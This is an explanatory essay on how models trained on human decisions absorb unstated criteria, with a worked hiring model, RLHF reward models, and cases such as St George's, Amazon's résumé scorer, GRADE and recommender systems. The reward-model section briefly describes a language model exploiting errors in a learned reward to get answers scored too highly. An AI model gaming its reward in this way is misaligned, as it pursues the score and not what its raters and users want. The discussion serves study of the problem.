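# Unstated Criteria in Models Trained on Human Decisions

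## How a model learns criteria that nobody wrote down

Many machine-learning models learn from records of what people decided. A company that wants software to sort job applications can train it on several years of applications and the recruiters' choices. Hospitals have X-rays with the radiologists' readings attached, and chatbot developers pay people to pick the better of two answers. The model then has to predict what a person would have decided in a new case.

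The people who supply the examples usually have a guideline or can at least name what they look for. Their decisions may also depend on factors that no guideline mentions and that they would not mention themselves, sometimes because they are unaware of them. A model that predicts the decisions well reproduces the influence of both the stated and unstated factors, and ordinary training does not distinguish between them.

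An *evaluator*, or *rater*, is a person whose decisions or judgments serve as training data. A *stated criterion* is a consideration that should decide the case according to the guidelines or the evaluators themselves. An *unstated criterion* systematically affects evaluators' decisions but appears in neither the guidelines nor the evaluators' own accounts. A one-time mistake, such as a recruiter misreading a file, is not an unstated criterion because it isn't systematic. The *revealed weight* of a feature is how much it affects decisions, whether or not anyone intended it to, as estimated from the decisions rather than from what evaluators say.

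This risk takes different forms in different kinds of automated decisions. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes between software that applies a written rule, models that imitate people's informal judgments, and models that predict an outcome such as loan repayment. Unstated criteria enter most directly through imitation. According to the chapter, people who build imitative models want a similar set of decisions, but do not necessarily want to recover the weights that past decision makers gave to each consideration.

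### An invented hiring case

Suppose a firm's recruiters decide whom to interview, and the firm records three facts about each applicant, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. T is whether the applicant did well on a work-sample test, E is whether they have relevant experience, and P is whether they attended one of a few favoured universities. The recruiters say that they weigh T and E equally, and they do not mention universities.

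Their actual decisions follow this formula:

log odds of an interview = −2 + 1.5T + 1.0E + 1.2P

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log odds of z correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with none of the three attributes has log odds of −2, or a 12% chance of an interview. The chances for all eight possible applicants are as follows.

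| Test (T) | Experience (E) | Favoured university (P) | Log odds | Chance of interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −2.0 | 12% |
| no | yes | no | −1.0 | 27% |
| no | no | yes | −0.8 | 31% |
| yes | no | no | −0.5 | 38% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.2 | 55% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 | 62% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.7 | 67% |
| yes | yes | yes | 1.7 | 85% |

Applicants who did well on the test and went to a favoured university, but have no experience, get an interview 67% of the time, compared with 62% for applicants who did well on the test and have experience but went to another university. By the recruiters' own account, the second group should have the higher rate, because it meets both of their criteria and the first group meets only one. The recruiters also say they weight the two criteria equally, but their decisions reveal a weight of 1.5 for the test (T) and 1.0 for experience (E).

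### Why imitation picks up both kinds

The firm then trains a model on these decisions. For each past applicant, the model predicts the probability p of an interview, and a loss function measures how bad the prediction was. The standard loss is −log p if the recruiters invited the applicant and −log(1 − p) if they did not. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, which is calculated from the predictions and decisions without reference to the guideline.

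Suppose a model has the right weights for T and E but a weight of zero on P. It predicts that 38% of applicants with T and P will be invited, while the recruiters invite 67% of them. Its average loss on those applicants is about 0.81. Raising the weight on P to 1.2 brings the prediction to 67% and the loss down to about 0.64, which is the lowest possible because the recruiters' decisions are partly random. Training therefore raises the weight, and with enough past cases it ends up near 1.2, by the same arithmetic that gave the test score a weight of 1.5.

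Deleting the university from the file may not help much, because the model can use a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about another feature. If graduates of the favoured universities tend to list the same student societies or use their careers offices' résumé template, the model can give weight to those instead.

A model can learn to use the template even if no recruiter ever looked at it, because a feature can predict a decision without having caused it, and using that feature lowers the training loss either way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Both receive the view through the windshield, but the dashboard is blacked out for one of them. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network that receives the dashboard view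 drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the brake indicator is lit, and the indicator lights up only after someone brakes. The paper also reproduces earlier results from a driving simulator, in which a model with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than a model without them but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

Later work has not solved this problem. *GABRIL* (2025), which proposes guiding such models with records of where people look, observes that training on demonstrations alone has no explicit mechanism to make a model rely on causes. *CIVIL* (2025), on robots that learn from visual demonstrations, adds that the fault can stay hidden because wrong weights do not harm performance as long as the correlations in the training data hold. If the firm moved every résumé into a standard form, the template would disappear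 and the model's preference for favoured universities would weaken, but the recruiters' preference would not. A weight inside a model is therefore only a clue to what evaluators do until someone tests it on the evaluators.

### Why shared habits survive and slips do not

Some human quirks average out in large amounts of data. Suppose every recruiter enters the opposite of the intended decision one time in ten, at random. The 67% and 62% in the example become 63% and 60%. All the probabilities move toward one half and the model's weights shrink a little, but the ranking stays the same because the errors don't favour any applicant. Quirks that differ between people can also cancel out, as when one recruiter favours a university that a colleague dislikes.

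A habit that most evaluators share does not average out across their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, express this as a formula for people who compare chatbot answers. Let p₀ be the rate at which raters would choose one answer over another under ordinary conditions, f the fraction of judgments they make under a condition that sways them, and δ the size of the sway. The recorded rate is then p₀ + fδ. If a fifth of the judgments come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points likelier to choose the warmer answer, a rate of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting ten times as many judgments would give a more precise estimate of the 53% but would not bring it back to 50%. A large workforce does not help either if its members work under the same conditions. They calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation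 of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate but does not change its size. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a shift in the data behind a real chatbot.

Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call a shorter, wider zone, an irregular oval. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that a robot umpire trained on umpires' calls would enforce the oval. They complain more broadly that people who automate expert judgment tend to confuse what an expert says in a given instance with what the expert knows.

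The model may even apply the habit more consistently than the people did. Imitation can smooth out inconsistencies between decision makers, which Barocas and colleagues count as an advantage. But in the hiring case, it smooths out recruiters' occasional failures to look at the university along with mistakes such as losing a file.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers use the same kind of imitation in a less obvious way. It is much easier to ask a person which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. Records of which of two or more answers a rater preferred are called *preference data*. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and developers use it in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can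 follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then have the language model generate answers and adjust it toward those that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and training on tasks with checkable answers. It mostly concerns style and preferences that are hard to quantify, where one would expect unstated criteria to matter.

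Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. An option that leads by one point gets 73%, and one that leads by two gets 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training minimises −log of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, so the loss again contains a prediction and a decision, but no guideline.

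Fitting a reward model is much like fitting the hiring model. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose the recruiters compared applicants in pairs, with the same weights as before. The −2 would cancel, and the applicant with T and P would score 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 higher than the one with T and E. The recruiters would then choose the favoured graduate 55% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn the 0.2 difference.

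In real comparisons, the answers differ in many ways at once. Liu and colleagues take an example from a public dataset in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, mentions that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer, more cautious and more polite, so this one comparison counts in favor of all four features. Identifying which of them influenced the rater requires many comparisons in which the features vary independently.

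Training against the score can then enlarge a small preference. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the new model close to its starting point, and the weaker the penalty, the further the model moves toward whatever scores well. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through, a shift in the score difference between two answers multiplies their relative odds by e^(shift / penalty strength). The move from 50% to 53% corresponds to a shift of about 0.12, which, with a penalty strength of 0.1, more than triples the odds of the favoured answer relative to the other. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the training signal still comes from those comparisons and reflects whatever influenced the raters.

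### Three problems that resemble this one

A model can go wrong because its label measures the wrong outcome. The best-known case is a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted future medical spending as a proxy for medical need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) recounts an earlier analysis that found Black patients were less likely to get into the program than white patients with the same need. The developers could improve such a tool by predicting a more direct measure of health. In the hiring case, the label accurately records the decisions the firm set out to imitate, and the problem is how the recruiters made them. The two kinds of problem overlap. Barocas and colleagues observe that many supposedly objective targets are themselves human judgments, since somebody had to decide what counted as an example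 of the target.

A trained model can also exploit errors in its score. A reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, so a language model trained to score well may find answers that the reward model scores too highly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that optimising a wrongly learned reward tends to push behaviour away from the situations in the training data, into regions where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low. In principle, showing the high-scoring answers to the raters can distinguish this from an unstated criterion. The score is wrong if the raters dislike those answers, but if they like them for a reason that nobody listed, the reward model has correctly picked up an unstated criterion.

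The remaining problem is that outcomes are recorded only for the people someone selected, which can reverse the usual expectation. For example, a firm learns how productive an applicant is only if it hires that applicant. Rambachan and Roth (2020) found in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the effect of prejudice in the selection depends on what the model predicts.

Their argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose two groups of applicants look alike on paper, and true productivity in each group is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The hiring manager can judge productivity correctly, partly from impressions that never enter the records. The manager hires anyone from group A whose productivity would be at least 50 but requires at least 70 from group B.

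1. The manager hires half of group A and 30% of group B.
2. Because the bar for group B is higher, the members of group B who get through are better on average: 85, against 75 for group A.
3. A model that predicts the manager's *decision* from the paper record gives group A the better score, 50% against 30%. It inherits the bias.
4. A model that predicts *productivity*, and learns only from the people hired, gives group B the better score, 85 against 75. It reverses the bias, and the harsher the manager was, the more it favours group B.
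5. A model that learns from all applicants, with a productivity of zero for everyone the manager rejected, predicts 37.5 for group A and 25.5 for group B. The bias is back.

The true average is 50 in both groups, so the reversed prediction is no more accurate than the inherited one and errs in the opposite direction. Reversal also requires three conditions together: outcomes are missing for people who were not selected, the selector holds the groups to different thresholds, and the selector uses relevant information that the data lack. If the manager had known only what was in the records, the people selected from group B would not have been better than their records suggested.

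Rambachan and Roth checked the result in a simulation with New York police records of stops from 2008 to 2013. They took stops in which officers had searched someone and selectively removed some of them to create datasets with more or less bias against African Americans. Bias here means searching the disfavoured group too often, whereas in hiring it means selecting them too rarely, but the result still held. As the bias grew, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict the search itself placed more of them there. The theory assumes that the outcome is measured without bias and that prejudice changes the selector's threshold for a group rather than, say, distorting the selector's predictions through stereotypes. If the model is not allowed to use group membership and cannot infer it from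 other features, the effect can go either way.

At the invented firm, the effect of the recruiters' preference for certain universities depends on which label the model is trained to predict. A model trained on the recruiters' interview decisions learns the same preference. A model trained on job performance among the people hired might well penalise those universities, if their graduates were hired despite being weaker on things the firm never recorded.

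### Where unstated criteria come from

Some unstated criteria reflect tacit skill. Programmers once tried to automate experts' work by writing out their reasoning as rules. Barocas and colleagues say these "expert systems" failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reason. Asking people to label examples avoided this problem. An experienced recruiter may see from a work sample that its author checks things twice, without being able to explain how she knows. A model trained on her decisions might learn to recognize this too, so an unstated criterion need not be an error.

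Other unstated criteria come from prejudice or convenience. The two are hard to separate, since a stereotype is partly a way to decide quickly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured their own group more when they acted automatically, and a medical study in which clinicians were more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A program trained on those clinicians' judgments would learn to miss the same problems, much as an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London copied its selectors' discrimination. People can also rely on a criterion without any ill will, simply because it is quick to check. The name of a university takes much less time to read than a work sample. In a chatbot's answer, a confident tone is easier to notice than a factual mistake, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*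 (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Unstated criteria can also come from the way the judging was set up. Radiologists who have seen several clear X-rays in a row may come to feel that a positive one is due, so the order of the cases affects their readings. According to research that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical algorithm that accounted for this, and usually nobody records how long the radiologist had been working. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that chatbot raters who spend their days with distressing material may similarly come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence of strain comes mostly from the related work of content moderation, not from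 people who rank answers.

The decisions alone seldom show where a criterion came from. The recruiters' weight of 1.2 for a favoured university could come from a sound hunch about what its graduates can do, a liking for people with backgrounds like their own, or a screening form that prints the university in large type next to the name. The firm's records, and any model trained on them, would look the same in each case, but redesigning the form would reduce the weight only if the form had produced it.

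## Hiring and admissions models that copied their selectors

In December 1986 two senior lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, A. Burke and J. Collier, reported their school to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality. They said the computer program that did the first screening of applicants discriminated against women and people with non-European names. The commission investigated and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination.

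### St George's Hospital Medical School

*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) recounts how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

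As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 people who applied to St George's each year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin. St George's interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, or about 500 people, so this would be roughly one lost interview for every eight it gave.

Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced what the selectors were already doing. The high correlation supports this inference less well than it might seem to, because 60 applicants are only 3% of the pool, and a program could treat those 60 quite differently from the panel and still agree with it closely overall. The way Franglen built the program is better evidence. He modelled it on the staff's choices, and it would have been odd to work out applicants' origins from their surnames unless that helped to reproduce the gradings. Human selectors elsewhere showed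 a similar pattern. The Independent reported two surveys of British medical schools, one of which found white applicants about one and a half times as likely to get in as other applicants. A breakdown of the panel's own gradings by name and sex would settle the matter, but Lowry and Macpherson do not give one.

Unlike a trained model, this program contained rules that a person had written, so anyone who opened it could have read the penalty. But many of the staff involved in selection did not know what it contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. The bias was not apparent from the school's results either, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Such figures mean little without the corresponding share of applicants, which nobody could calculate because the form did not record race.

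### Amazon's résumé scorer

The Amazon case is more famous but much less well documented. Most of what is publicly known comes from one Reuters report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

An Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models that rated job candidates from one to five stars, according to people familiar with the project. Each model covered a particular job function or location, and the team taught the models to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. They were trained on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.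 They gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to ignore particular terms, but they might still have discriminated in other ways, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

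Dastin never states what the models were trained to predict, and the interpretation of the case depends on this. The shortage of women among past applicants is not enough by itself to explain the bias, although press accounts such as *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) attribute the bias to it. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply, equally qualified, and recruiters hire 10% of each group. The firm hires 90 men and 10 women, but the word "women's" on a résumé does not predict whether the applicant was hired. A model trained to distinguish hired applicants from rejected ones would not systematically penalise the word, though its estimate of the word's effect would be imprecise because it had seen few examples.

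Two explanations would fit the penalty better. Recruiters may have turned down women more often than similar men, in which case a model trained on their decisions copied a real preference. Or the models may have scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past applicants or employees. A word that is rare among past résumés would then lower the score even if every recruiter had been scrupulously fair. Dastin's description of models that observed patterns in submitted résumés fits this second explanation at least as well as the first. (If the label was a later performance rating, the judgments in question would be those of managers.)

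The same people told Dastin that the tool often recommended unqualified candidates and gave results almost at random, which would be strange if it had copied Amazon's recruiters accurately. So the report is decent evidence that a model can pick up gendered wording, but weak evidence about what the recruiters preferred.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained GRADE to predict admissions to the computer science PhD program at the University of Texas at Austin. They used 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labeled with the committee's decision to admit or reject. In the 2013 season, GRADE scored every new applicant and listed the strongest and weakest parts of each file. Reviewers read the files in the middle of the ranking in full and only had to check those at the top and bottom. The number of full reviews per applicant fell by 71% compared with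 2011.

The model is a logistic regression, like the one for the invented firm, with a penalty that sets a feature's weight to zero unless the feature improves the predictions enough. It used 58 of the 427 features. High undergraduate grades and a high score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard admissions test, greatly improved an applicant's predicted chances. A good verbal score helped only applicants whose quantitative score was also high. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" in recommendation letters predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. Applicants in machine learning and robotics had worse chances because the department received so many strong applications in those areas.

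Graduate grades had zero weight in the model. Waters and Miikkulainen left out the required statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions. The committee may have paid little attention to statements, or the features tried may have missed what reviewers responded to. Those features summarized which words a statement contained, and would probably not capture whether a research plan made sense. The zero weight for graduate grades is also ambiguous, since many applicants had no such grades and the grades may have added little to what the other features already showed.

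Waters and Miikkulainen also included each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin among the model's inputs. All three received zero weight, which Waters and Miikkulainen took to indicate that the department's decisions "are based on academic merit". This inference fails for several reasons.

One of the model's highest-weighted features was the past admission odds of the applicant's last institution. For each university, the system counted how many earlier applicants the committee had admitted and rejected, and converted the counts to log odds, with an adjustment for universities that had sent few applicants. Without that adjustment, a college with 10 admissions out of 40 applicants gets ln(10/30), or about −1.1, and a college with 2 out of 40 gets ln(2/38), or about −2.9. If the committee had undervalued graduates of women's colleges or historically Black universities, those institutions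 would have had lower log odds, and the model would have applied those lower values to later applicants from the same institutions. Adding gender or ethnicity to the model might then not have improved its predictions.

Suppose that most graduates of the invented firm's favoured universities are men, and that the recruiters look at the university but never at the applicant's sex. A model with access to both would put all the weight on the university and none on sex. Women with the same test results and experience as men would still get fewer interviews. The zero weight on sex would correctly describe what the recruiters looked at, but it would not make attendance at a favoured university a measure of merit.

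The penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute weights, could have removed even a direct preference from the model. For a yes-or-no feature such as membership of an ethnic group, the weight stays at exactly zero unless the number of group members admitted differs by more than λ from the number that the rest of the model predicts. In an invented example, λ is 5 and the other features predict that 8 of a group's 40 applicants will be admitted. If the committee admitted only half that number, the shortfall of 4 would be less than λ and the weight would be zero. Waters and Miikkulainen report neither λ nor the size of each group, so readers cannot tell how large a preference the model would have missed.

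The department used GRADE for seven years. After a talk by the two developers drew criticism from graduate students and from physicists at the University of Maryland, Inside Higher Ed reported that the department had stopped using it. Critics raised the point about women's colleges and historically Black universities, and added that letter writers describe men and women differently. Manish Raghavan, who studied algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how scores differed between demographic groups. The developers replied that the system was meant only to reproduce what the committee had been doing before 2013. The university said it dropped GRADE because the software had become hard to maintain, and that at least one faculty member had looked at every application.

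GRADE gives unusually clear evidence that a model can learn a committee's habits in judging institutions, because its developers built a feature from those habits and that feature strongly influenced the model's predictions. None of this shows that the committee discriminated.

### When a model does better than its selectors

A model trained on past selections can be less biased than the people who made them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment with such a model at a large company hiring software engineers. The model learned to predict job offers from several hundred thousand past applications. It then scored about 40,000 new applications and selected roughly 800 candidates with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random half of these candidates went straight to an interview, while the rest went through the usual human screening.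 Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

Candidates whom the model chose but the human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by code added and deleted. Many had unconventional backgrounds, such as a less prestigious college, no referral or no previous experience. The 2020 paper is an unfinished draft with some comparison figures still blank, so the exact sizes of these effects are less reliable than their direction.

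According to Cowgill, the screeners' inconsistency kept the model from simply copying them. Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose which of two applicants to interview, one from group A, which they tend to favour, and one from group B. 60% of group B would pass the interview, but only 30% of group A would. The firm records a 1 for everyone who gets an offer and a 0 for everyone else, including people it never interviewed.

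Suppose the pass rate is 60% for group B and 30% for group A. If recruiters pick the group B applicant 20% of the time, the records show offers for 0.2 × 60% = 12% of group B and 0.8 × 30% = 24% of group A. A model trained on these records always picks group A, which is worse than the recruiters, who sometimes picked group B. If recruiters pick group B 40% of the time, the offer rates become 24% for group B and 18% for group A, and the model always picks group B. With these pass rates, the model corrects the recruiters' bias only if they are inconsistent enough to pick group B more than a third of the time.

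This correction depends on using offers as the label, because an applicant receives an offer only if the recruiter chose them and they then did well. If the firm had recorded only the recruiters' choices, the rates in the second case would have been 40% for group B and 60% for group A, and the model would have favoured group A. This would have been true however inconsistent the recruiters were, unless they chose at random. St George's matched its program to the panel's gradings, and GRADE learned from the committee's decisions. Neither used a later outcome, so neither could have improved on its selectors in this way.

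Cowgill also found that models fit the records best when the selectors were consistent, and that such models are the most likely to copy the selectors' bias. The close match at St George's should therefore not have reassured anyone. In Cowgill's experiment, candidates with negatively weighted features often gained from the switch to the algorithm, because the human screeners had penalised those features more. So even an accurate account of Amazon's penalty for "women's" would not show whether women would have fared worse with the tool than with the recruiters.

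Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared models trained on different labels, using data from 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the firm hired only about 10% of those it interviewed.

One of the models imitated the recruiters' choice of whom to interview. It did this fairly well, ranking an applicant who got an interview above one who did not 77% of the time. Among the people interviewed, however, its scores had a very weak negative correlation with being hired. A model trained on hiring outcomes did better. Li and colleagues used each model to choose the top half of the interviewees. The firm had hired about 7% of the people only the imitation model chose and 17% of the people only the outcome model chose.

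They then asked whom each method would have interviewed from the full pool. A third method, the exploring model, also predicts hiring but adds a bonus for applicants unlike those in its training data, about whom its predictions are uncertain. The bonus shrinks as the model learns from the results of those interviews.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
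|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model trained on hiring outcomes | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The last two hiring rates are estimates because many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated how these applicants would have done from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed, which works only if recruiters were not acting on useful information missing from the data. They could check this because the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random. If strict screeners had been using such information, the few applicants they let through should have done better than those let through by lenient screeners, but they did not.

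That result may also explain why the reversal that Rambachan and Roth described did not appear for race. The reversal depends on selectors knowing something relevant that the records omit. These recruiters apparently had no such knowledge, and the model trained on outcomes cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half.

It isn't clear what caused that cut. "Hired" is itself a human decision. Interviewers at this firm graded candidates on technical and communication skills and on "cultural fit", and then voted. The outcome model may have learned the interviewers' unstated criteria in place of the recruiters'. It may also have had too few Black and Hispanic interviewees to learn from, or responded to real differences in the recorded qualifications. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measure quality by the firm's own choices. They also had performance ratings and promotions for a small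 group of employees, and the models trained on hiring tracked these better than the imitation model did.

The exploring model deliberately collects results for people the firm would normally have passed over, which Cowgill's screeners supplied by accident. At this firm, it raised both the estimated hiring rate and the Black and Hispanic share well above the recruiters' levels, so better hires did not require the low share that the ordinary outcome model produced.

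### Language-model screeners and the people who follow them

An employer can now ask a general-purpose language model to rate résumés without supplying any past decisions. Its criteria must then come from elsewhere, such as the text it learned from or the judgments of the people who rated its answers. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a randomised experiment in which leading models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* covers tests that instead found a preference for names that sound white or male. Because the two results differ on gender, it would be unwise to assume that all AI screening has the same bias. An employer would have to test the model it uses, for example by swapping the names on otherwise identical résumés.

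People usually make the final choice, but they may rely heavily on the model's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other racial group, and all four had comparable qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants. Attentive participants therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The experimenters simulated the model's recommendations so that they could control how biased they were.

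Without recommendations, participants chose a white majority for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. Moderately biased recommendations, based on how three real language models had ranked such résumés, raised this share to 75% when they favoured white candidates and lowered it to 25% when the experimenters reversed the bias. Recommendations that included every white candidate and nobody from the other group raised the share to 90%, and the opposite recommendations lowered it to 9%. In some conditions, even participants who considered the recommendations poor shifted toward them.

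These participants were not professional recruiters, and they could easily follow the recommendation without choosing a worse candidate, because the four serious candidates were about equally good. Cowgill found a smaller shift among real screeners. Those who knew that the algorithm had chosen a candidate agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% of the time for those who judged similar candidates without knowing. Deference can also reduce a bias. In a field experiment by Avery and colleagues, evaluators rated women lower than men, but seeing the applicants' AI scores closed the gap.

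If a firm later trains a new model on decisions that people made with such advice, the training data will contain the old model's preferences. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had no measurable racial preference without advice, yet a model trained on their advised choices would learn one. Nobody retrained a model in that study, so this is an inference, but GRADE came close to it in practice. In 2013 reviewers saw GRADE's score before they judged a file, and if they agreed with it after a quick check, they used it in place of a score of their own. Waters and Miikkulainen expected later versions to improve as the committee's new decisions were added to the training data. GRADE would already have influenced many of those decisions, and the admit-or-reject labels don't show which ones. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners in the control group did not see the algorithm's choices,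 so the company had a separate set of decisions that people had made on their own.

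## Recommender systems that learned from hurried choices

Much of the data behind a social media feed comes from people who were hardly deciding at all, unlike a recruiter who turns down an applicant. They lingered on a video, tapped a headline or scrolled past a friend's photograph. The platform's *ranker*, the model that orders items for each user, learns to predict these responses and puts the items most likely to engage the user at the top. The users are its evaluators, although few would think of a tap as a judgment, and the ranker learns whatever habits lie behind their taps.

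People often click on things they would not say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that records what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones, then more of them. Its forecasts of what the owner will eat are accurate throughout, but the owner ends up eating far more than they meant to.

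Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as what someone would choose on reflection, but the data contain only behaviour, so the designer has to work backwards. Another year of pantry records would only improve the forecast of how much the owner eats. Working backwards also requires a theory from psychology of how people come to act against their own wishes. This approach has had modest success in search engines. People click more on results near the top of the page, partly because they stop reading early. Once eye-tracking studies had measured this habit, engineers could allow for it when they learned from clicks.

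The argument depends on the designer's goal, since a company that only wants people to scroll more has no inversion problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also accept that quick, habitual choices can be better than deliberate ones when people are well practiced and the setting is predictable, and that nobody can measure a person's "true" preferences.

### A choice model and three film experiments

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested a specific theory of this kind. People tend to favour their own group more when they choose quickly, so a ranker that learns from quick choices should favour it more too. Their working paper gives a formula for the probability that a user clicks on an item:

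P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

Here u is how much the user would want the item on reflection, and g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is larger for fast choices than for slow ones. Suppose u is 1, and b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for fast ones. The user clicks on 73% of items from their own group. For outsiders' items they want just as much, the rate is 71% when they choose slowly and 65% when they choose fast. A ranker trained only on clicks from fast choices would treat the outsiders' items as less wanted.

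The formula gives the wrong result for items that people usually pass over. These have a negative u, and multiplying u by a number below 1 moves it closer to zero, which makes a click more likely. With u = −1, the user would click on 27% of their own group's items and, in a hurry, on 35% of the outsiders' items. This matters because participants in the experiments chose fewer than one film in five. Subtracting b·g from u would express the same idea without this problem and give group membership an ordinary weight, like the recruiters' 1.2 for a favoured university. The experiments don't rely on the exact formula.

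In the first experiment, 981 Americans each picked four films from a list of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. The films appeared three at a time, each with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, such as "Amanda A." The names signaled race and gender, and the experimenters assigned them to films at random, so the films could not explain a preference for some names over others. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty of time. The others had five minutes, were told this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

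Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender shared their race or gender. For rushed participants the difference was 3.1 points, compared with a rate of about 18% for films with other recommenders. (The paper's regression results imply slightly lower figures, 0.9 and 3.0.) Only the preference among rushed participants is clearly different from zero. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranker on each set of choices and applied both to the same held-out participants. The ranker trained on unhurried choices placed films whose recommender shared the participant's race or gender about 1 slot higher than other films, and the one trained on rushed choices placed them 2.7 slots higher.

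The second experiment used 753 white men so that the participants' own group would be simpler to define. They preferred their own group by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 when rushed, but neither figure was statistically significant. The rankers trained on their choices still placed own-group films higher, by 1.9 and 3.3 slots respectively, and both gaps were statistically significant.

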